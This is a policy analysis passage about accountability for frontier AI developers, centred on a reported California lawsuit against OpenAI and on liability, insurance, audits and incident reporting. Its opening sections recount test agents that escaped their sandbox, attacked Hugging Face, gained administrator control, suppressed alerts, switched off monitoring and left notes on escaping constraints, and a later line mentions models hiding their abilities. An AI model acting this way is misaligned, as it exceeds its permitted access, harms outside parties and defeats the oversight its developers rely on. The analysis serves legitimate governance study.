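On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically about the alleged cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had already explained that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

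The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges a gap between what OpenAI told people and what it did:

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state alleges happened |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections of its public models while training and experimenting |
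| It ran experimental tests under strict control, with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, for weeks, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out | It used an environment that it should have known agents could exploit, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous when it tested them.

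OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In some of the known incidents, agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites and attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, gaining administrator control of critical systems. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

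The state makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, disgorgement (the surrender of profits from the misconduct), and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

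The deception claim is probably easier to connect to the errors that leave a model under-protected. OpenAI has admitted a gap in its monitoring of tool use. If the state can show that the company promised constant oversight, that promise overstated the safeguard. A general promise to take safety seriously would be much weaker evidence of deception.

Both sides can find precedents on nuisance. Ten California counties and cities sued paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful, and won an order requiring the companies to pay for cleaning it up. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products. The state's complaint is closer to a traditional nuisance case because it concerns a dangerous activity that spread to other people's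 property, and OpenAI wasn't selling the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and rules for disclosing misalignment, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, saying the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

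The argument that the whole industry has this problem may explain why the nonprofits sued five companies, but it is a limited defense, because Hand's court held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if it showed that no known method could have contained the agents, but it would then have to explain why it ran the test without a way to contain them.

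No court has ruled on any of this. The latest report on the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, covers a newsletter Bonta sent on November 22 and mentions no new filing.

Even a complete victory for California wouldn't settle whether a court would penalize a developer for a false negative. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still didn't protect the public adequately. A plaintiff suing over a missed capability would have to argue that the developer should have known about it but didn't.

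### Other government action

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said OpenAI was "on notice of the risks" because an agent had left notes on how to escape its constraints and earlier tests had found monitoring systems disconnected. They told OpenAI to preserve its records on the attack, including any staff concerns about test safeguards. If OpenAI destroyed those records, a court could penalize it for that alone.

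They also demanded that OpenAI stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. This would have ended a dangerous activity, but also one of the main ways to find out whether a model has reached Critical. A long halt to testing therefore makes sense only if the developer also holds back the model.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is investigating several AI companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed receiving an investigative demand from the agency. Such a demand seeks information and doesn't accuse the company of wrongdoing. Even if the agency finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offense. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates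 that order. Its main contribution might therefore be binding promises about future testing.

Before California's suit, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over how ChatGPT treats its users. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General is suing under that state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and disgorgement, and is also suing Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

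### Would the penalty change the decision?

A developer that thinks only about money will compare the cost of caution with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being held liable multiplied by the amount it would have to pay. Suppose delaying a release to finish testing would cost $10 million, while releasing now would carry a 50% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected penalty is $500,000, so releasing now saves $9.5 million. At a 50% chance, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to make the delay worthwhile.

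A developer's chance of being held liable for a false negative is probably much lower than 50%, because somebody first has to discover the error. If outsiders discover one error in five and win half of the resulting cases, the chance is 10%, and the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the developer. Raising the discovery rate to four in five would deter as much as quadrupling the fine.

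In California's case, 80 violations at $2,500 each would come to $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two named companies. At Florida's rate, 80 violations would cost up to $800,000. All of these sums are too small to affect a decision about training a frontier model.

The state could instead count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on about 240,000 such violations at $1,250 each. If a court found that OpenAI had made 100,000 misleading communications, the maximum penalty would be $250 million per defendant, or $2,500 each. The state would have to prove those violations, and a blog post that many people read might not count as many violations.

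The injunction and disgorgement are likely to matter more than the $200,000 penalty. If a week's delay costs OpenAI $10 million, a court order that stopped some testing for four weeks would cost it $40 million, or 200 times the penalty. An injunction can also require monitoring of every test, which a fine can't. Disgorgement could be large, but the state would have to connect particular profits to the unsafe testing. An experimental model with no customers may have earned nothing directly, and a company that loses money could argue that it has no profits to give up.

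The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and executives' time, which all make caution more attractive. It also assumes that caution would remove the risk of a penalty. If a developer expects to be sued after any disaster, no matter how carefully it tests, the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model causes even if it had been careful. Victims wouldn't have to show which test was inadequate, and a developer would gain nothing by keeping its staff ignorant. It would also have a reason to ask whether to build a particularly dangerous model at all, which courts mostly don't consider in negligence cases if the developer took reasonable care. US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

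The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for treating the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems this way. But he thinks ordinary damages would still deter too little, because nobody could collect them after a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. He therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something far worse.

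Suppose a developer's conduct creates a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer could never pay for the disaster. Suppose the same conduct also has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident that reaches court. To make the developer face the full $1 billion in advance, the court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for that accident, since 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion.

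The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. It did limited damage, but it showed that agents could escape and attack an unrelated company without their developer noticing. If a court had applied Weil's rule, OpenAI might have owed far more than Hugging Face lost.

The award would be difficult to calculate. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and no evaluation can reliably distinguish those two probabilities. Current US law also restricts punitive damages. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If the accident did $5 million of harm, the limit would be about $45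 million instead of $10 billion. Weil's proposal would need new legislation, and a statute might not overcome the constitutional limit. The proposal also depends on someone suing, and a victim that does business with the developer may prefer not to.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to prove causation. In a civil case, this usually means showing that, more likely than not, the harm wouldn't have happened without the model. If a model multiplies attackers' success rate by *r*, the share of successful attacks that happened because of the model is 1 − 1/*r*, which exceeds 50% only when *r* is greater than 2. US courts have used similar reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

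In the laboratory trial of biology novices, the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. A model with that effect on real attacks would cause about 29% of the successful ones. If this statistic were the only evidence, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing even though its model had increased the number of successful attacks.

Chat logs could solve the problem in some cases, for instance if they showed the model correcting an error that the attacker was unlikely to notice, but logs won't exist when an attacker runs a model privately from published weights. An attacker may also have used three companies' models and a textbook. Legislators could make developers pay in proportion to the risk they added, but a court would need a good estimate of *r* for each model.

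Courts are also slow. The California lead paint case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. If a developer keeps releasing major models roughly every 110 days, it would release about 60 during a case of that length. A judge can order urgent measures sooner, but only once somebody knows there is a problem.

### What insurance could and couldn't do

If developers had to carry liability insurance, victims could collect damages even if the company had run out of money. Insurers might also charge lower premiums to developers that test thoroughly, which would reward care before anyone got hurt. An insurer with billions at stake would have a strong reason to demand the refusal rates and trial numbers that a system card may omit.

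According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that no single insurer, and potentially not even the entire industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are adding broad AI exclusions to ordinary policies while starting to sell separate AI coverage, much as they did with cyber risk. Smaller losses can also exceed a company's coverage. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

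A developer's own wealth is not a good substitute, because most of it could vanish the week after a disaster. Investors expect to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, more than the damage in many disaster scenarios, but that value depends on future sales. If a disaster does $500 billion of harm and leaves the company with $50 billion, the most the company can lose in a lawsuit is a tenth of the harm.

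Nuclear power offers a model for covering losses too large for one company to pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to deal with anything beyond it. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' testing, since they would help pay for one another's mistakes. But it would cover only a small part of the losses in the worst cases, and only a handful of AI companies would contribute, compared with nearly a hundred reactors in the nuclear fund.

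The required coverage would also have to depend on something other than the developer's own rating. If a model rated High needed ten times as much insurance as one rated below High, developers would have another reason to rate their models below High.

### Safe harbors for certified developers

A safe harbor would protect a developer from some or all liability if it met certain conditions, such as passing an outside audit. Supporters argue that this rewards testing and gives honest companies some certainty. Suppose a developer expects $50 million in liability without certification and $10 million with it. Certification is worth up to $40 million to the developer, so the developer might pay for much better tests.

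Ohio set a precedent in data security in 2018, when it gave companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework a legal defense against lawsuits over data breaches. Recognized AI standards are much less mature than those frameworks, and a certifier can miss the same danger as the developer. If certification gave developers full immunity, a false negative would let the model reach attackers under weak safeguards, and the certificate would block the victims' claims.

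How strongly the law protects certified developers matters. California chose a weak version in SB 813, which treats a qualifying audit only as evidence. A stronger version would make courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A middle option would protect certified developers from punitive damages but still require them to compensate victims.

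However strong a safe harbor is, it should end when the developer withholds a bad result from the certifier or ignores new evidence that the rating is wrong. Otherwise, a developer with a certificate would be legally safer if it didn't investigate a researcher's warning. A safe harbor also shouldn't block court orders to fix a model, because these orders protect the public without punishing an honest mistake.

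### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. Businesses can't claim under it, so it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the older rules probably cover it unless a later update changes the model enough to make it a new product.

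The directive eases several of the problems that plaintiffs face in the United States:

- **Evidence.** Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that it is likely.
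- **Misuse by others.** A developer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a weakness in the product.

The claimant has to show that a defect caused the damage, and a court may not consider a model defective just because a criminal got useful help from it. But breaching mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect, if the rules were meant to prevent that kind of harm. Lawyers will probably argue over whether the AI Act's evaluation duties count as such rules.

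A developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model isn't liable if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although individual EU countries can restrict this defense. The relevant time includes the period when the model remains under the developer's control. For example, a developer might carefully clear a model in March, and a researcher might publish a new way to extract weapons advice from it in September. If someone used the model in an attack in June, the developer could argue that nobody could have known about the defect. This defense would be much weaker for an attack in November if the developer still ran the model on its own servers, because the defect was public by then and the developer could have fixed it.

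## How do the mechanisms conflict, and which combinations fit together?

Each accountability mechanism affects how well the others work. A lawsuit over a wrongly cleared model depends on records the developer wrote before anyone sued, and a fine for breaking a safety framework depends on what the developer chose to promise in it.

| Mechanism | Missed capability | Misapplied threshold | Overstated safeguards | Does it act before harm occurs? |
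|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Can discover | Can discover | Can discover | Yes, if somebody can stop the release |
| Disclosure | Can give clues | Can discover | Can give clues | Sometimes; outsiders usually read the report only after release |
| Outside audit | Can discover, with a helpful-only model | Can discover, with internal records | Can discover, with access to the working safeguards | Yes, if it comes before release |
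| Statutory penalties | Can punish a misleading claim and, in the EU, negligent testing | Can punish a broken framework | Can punish a misleading claim | Sometimes; a violation can come before any harm, and the EU can order a recall |
| Liability | Can punish careless testing | Can punish carelessness | Can punish carelessness or deception | Rarely, though a court can order changes |

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan calls auditing and disclosure the "detection layer" and liability the "consequence layer", and argues that auditing and disclosure bind nobody unless a consequence follows. But heavier consequences give developers, who write most of the records, a reason to weaken detection.

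### Punishment against candour

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely aim both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Firms that expect lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records.

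California's case against OpenAI gives developers a new reason to worry about publishing their research. According to Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites a report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, a finding OpenAI could have kept to itself. But if Bonta couldn't use anything OpenAI had published, a company could protect itself from almost any lawsuit by publishing the damaging evidence first.

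Aviation has a workable compromise. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish them, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports.

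In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes entering restricted airspace after another transmission blocked part of a controller's instruction. Because he reported it promptly, he got limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. The protection can cover carelessness, since a careless mistake is usually inadvertent, but it doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

That leniency is harder to justify for AI developers. A careless pilot shares the danger with the passengers, while the people harmed by a wrongly cleared model may have no connection to its developer. Air traffic controllers can also see on radar that a plane is in the wrong place, whereas an AI developer may hold the only evidence of its mistake.

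Copying the system doesn't guarantee that companies will use it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 US railroads joined a similar program, also run by NASA, and some later withdrew. They expect competition between AI developers to discourage reporting too.

In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes confidential reporting meant for learning rather than blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send a first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. They would have to report unauthorized access to another organization's systems even if the agent mistook those systems for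 a simulation.

SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection for reporting. Its list of reportable events focuses on what agents do, so it might not cover a developer's private discovery that its model's biology rating was too low. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub that would cover dangerous capabilities as well as incidents.

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run an incident-reporting hub, partly because NIST isn't a regulator. But NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. If Congress gave that center power over releases, developers would have less reason to trust NIST with reports of their mistakes.

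Voluntary reports also can't replace compulsory ones. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legally required system and treats frontier AI as "security-critical", like nuclear power and aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Reporting could be compulsory for serious harm and protected for near misses and doubts about a rating. One healthcare estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event.

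US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects repairs made after an accident, but not reports. It works like California's rule on such repairs, except that it also covers strict product liability. The plaintiff can still use evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

Rule 407 bars victims from using a corrected rating to prove negligence only if they were harmed before the correction, so a developer that corrects a wrongly cleared model's rating before anyone gets hurt gets no protection. Suppose an attacker uses the model in September, the developer raises its rating in October, and a second attacker succeeds in November before the new safeguards are ready. The November victims can use the October change to prove negligence, but the September victims can't. Federal courts have also often admitted a company's investigation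 of an accident even when they excluded the repairs that followed.

An AI reporting system could protect the report without protecting the underlying facts. If an engineer reported a badly run biology test, regulators couldn't use the report to seek a fine, and victims couldn't show it to a jury. Both could still obtain the test logs, which the developer would have to preserve. The developer would lose the report's protection if it had misled anyone about the model or failed to correct the problem by a deadline.

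Some careless developers would escape fines this way. That may be worth accepting to get earlier warnings, but victims should keep their right to compensation.

### Access against secrecy

An audit can create danger, because a leak of the model's weights could do more damage than the mistake the auditors were looking for. That risk is a strong reason to make auditors work on the developer's premises, but a weak reason to withhold approval records or refusal rates.

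Trade secrets are harder to separate from bad news. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could redact their reports for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. Khan considers these grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. The proposed annual audit would test whether the developer had followed its own framework, so it wouldn't check the redactions. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and giving somebody the power to settle disputes over redactions.

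CircleID similarly argues that a company should be able to correct errors and flag specific risks, but shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Exceptions should be narrow and time-limited. Deep access and strict secrecy can then coexist if someone independent reviews what the public doesn't see.

### Testing time against release

Delaying a model's release is expensive. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post by a former White House staffer, argues that developers earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Developers also learn how to improve safeguards from large-scale use, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. They can't plan for a test without knowing what counts as passing, and the post describes how the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model without telling companies what standard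 they would have to meet.

Developers can reasonably rely on real-world use to learn that a filter blocks too many medical questions, but not to learn that a model can help someone make a weapon. They could get some of the benefits of real-world use by first releasing a model whose safety is in doubt to a small group, although that group won't try everything the public would.

OpenAI's proposed federal framework would eventually require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The center could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and the developer could release the model if the center missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the center was busiest. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

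An automatic release on the deadline also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. With an automatic ban, however, an understaffed agency could hold back a harmless model indefinitely. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. The clock could also pause while the developer owes the evaluators documents or access, so that neither side gains by stalling.

### Fixed rules against rules that keep up

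Holden Karnofsky argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that AI risk management can't wait for the kind of risk assessment used in nuclear power. Nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a specific set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. AI developers face a much broader set of risks, and the most worrying models don't exist yet, so nobody can study them. Developing mature methods could take decades.

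He recommends that companies publish rough safety commitments early and revise them as they learn, much as they do with software. He would judge a company less by the rigor of its first version than by how often it revises its commitments and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves them.

This argument is persuasive for publishing an imperfect threshold, but less so for letting the developer change that threshold when a model is about to cross it. Karnofsky also wrote before California began fining companies for breaking their own frameworks. A company that might have published a rough commitment as an experiment now has to consider the legal consequences of breaking it.

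Vague rules also cause problems. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear requirements by denying that defects were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same defect. But precise rules can take years to write. Khan notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

Lawmakers could require developers to test for biological misuse, justify a safety margin, preserve the logs and reopen a rating when new evidence appears. These duties would stay fixed while technical bodies updated the tests and thresholds. Each model should have to meet the tests and thresholds in force when its final testing began. Later updates should be able to add safeguards to the model but not remove any.

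Changes to binding rules also need a fair process. Khan points to US administrative law, which generally requires public consultation and a reasoned explanation. These requirements slow updates, but they make it harder for a developer to rewrite a rule quietly with the regulator's help. Congress would also have to wait until a federal evaluator had working methods before cancelling state AI laws. Otherwise, developers could spend years without either form of oversight.

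### Certificates that become shields

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt into oversight by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. This would give developers a reason to accept oversight before Congress could agree to require it.

*Liability for Misuse of Models*, which analyses the proposal, explains that a developer could still be sued despite the shield if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people, or if the harm came from the developer's own use. Hugging Face would therefore probably still be able to sue over an attack like the one in July.

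The protection would apply when an outsider uses the model to make a weapon, which is how a biology false negative is most likely to hurt people. As a possible fix, Ball suggests limiting the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the protection could disappear entirely. But then a developer could owe nothing for a $499 million attack and face full liability for one that did slightly more damage.

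If auditors compete on speed and price, as Scholl expects, a developer could get this protection from liability by hiring a lenient one. A certificate could instead reduce fines but not the compensation owed to victims. Developers would gain less from certification, but victims could still claim compensation when an auditor had made a mistake.

### Over-classifying and promising less

If a law punishes developers only for underrating dangerous models, they have an incentive to rate every model as dangerous. Suppose the fine for underrating a dangerous model is $1 billion and outsiders discover half of these errors. For a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, a low rating carries an expected fine of $10 million. The developer will choose the higher rating if it costs only $5 million.

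Rating a model as dangerous is sensible caution if the rating brings good safeguards, but the cheapest way to escape the fine is to give that rating and add a filter that stops only casual misuse. The false negative would disappear from the company's records while the public remained just as exposed. Penalties for wrong ratings therefore need to come with tests of the safeguards. Companies also need a way to get a lower rating for harmless models, since needless restrictions do harm too.

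If a law punishes only broken promises, developers have an incentive to promise less. A developer that promises only to "consider" a pause, for example, avoids the risk of a fine for continuing. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The timing fits this incentive, although Anthropic cited competition from less careful rivals.

Companies have exploited this kind of gap in other fields. Wei and Heim cite evidence that when state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

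The remedy is a minimum set of duties that developers can't remove from their frameworks. If a developer promises more than the minimum, the law could excuse a reasonable, good-faith failure to keep that promise, as long as the developer disclosed the failure promptly. Making an ambitious promise would then carry less legal risk than ignoring a basic duty.

### One model under two regimes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 1. To save time, its evaluators tested a copy that refused 40% of the biology questions, and they counted each refusal as a failure. They rated the model below the threshold, although it can help a novice make a weapon. Without stronger safeguards, an attacker will use it in November and cause $300 million of harm. The dates and costs are invented.

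The first regime relies on disclosure and liability. Developers must publish refusal rates, and victims can sue over careless testing, but developers don't need outside approval to release a model. In the second regime, victims can also sue for negligence, but a public body assigns an auditor who can delay the release, and anyone can later report a mistake under the protections described above.

| Date | Disclosure and liability | Audit before release, with protected reporting |
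|---|---|---|
| January 20 | The developer writes its system card | The auditor receives a helpful-only version and the test logs |
| February 3 | No outsider has seen the results | The auditor reruns the test and discovers the error |
| March 1 | The developer releases the model and publishes the refusal rate | The developer delays the release to build safeguards |
| April 12 | A researcher notices the refusal rate and warns the developer, which does nothing | The developer releases the model with stronger safeguards |
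| November | An attacker causes $300 million of harm | The safeguards stop the attacker |
| Later | Victims sue and obtain the test logs and the warning | There is no attack to sue over |
| Who pays | Victims first, then the developer or its insurer if the victims win | The developer, for six weeks' delay and the audit |

If the delay costs $10 million a week and the audit costs $2 million, the developer pays $62 million under the second regime. It expects to pay $45 million under the first if the victims have a 15% chance of recovering everything. The developer would therefore prefer the first regime even if it knew the attack was coming, although the public would be much better off under the second.

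Disclosure could have prevented the attack more cheaply if the developer had acted on the researcher's warning in April. The developer would have lost no sales before release, and the published refusal rate would have replaced the audit. The first regime fails here because the developer can ignore the warning until somebody gets hurt. A legal duty to investigate credible warnings would fix much of this problem without requiring an audit.

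The second regime looks weaker if the evaluators made no mistake, because the auditor would have cleared the model too. Suppose they used the best available methods, but nobody could find the dangerous ability until a new prompting technique appeared in September. Under the first regime, an engineer who discovered the technique might hesitate to write it down, because the record could help a future plaintiff. Under the second, the engineer could file a protected report, and the body receiving it could warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

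If the attack came in August, before anyone knew about the technique, neither regime would prevent it or give the victims a negligence claim. Compensating them would require strict liability or a compensation fund, whatever happened before release.

Auditing every model could also cost more than it saves. Suppose developers release 100 models, five of them wrongly cleared, and each of those five has a 10% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. Catching one saves $500 million in expected harm. If the audit and delay cost $10 million per model, auditing all 100 costs $1 billion, so auditors have to catch at least two of the five to break even. If regulators could narrow the audits to 30 models that included all five, the cost would fall to $300 million and catching one would more than cover it.

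Regulators could choose those 30 from models that score close to a threshold. But a model that hides its abilities or refuses too many questions may score far below it, so regulators would also need to audit some low-scoring models at random.
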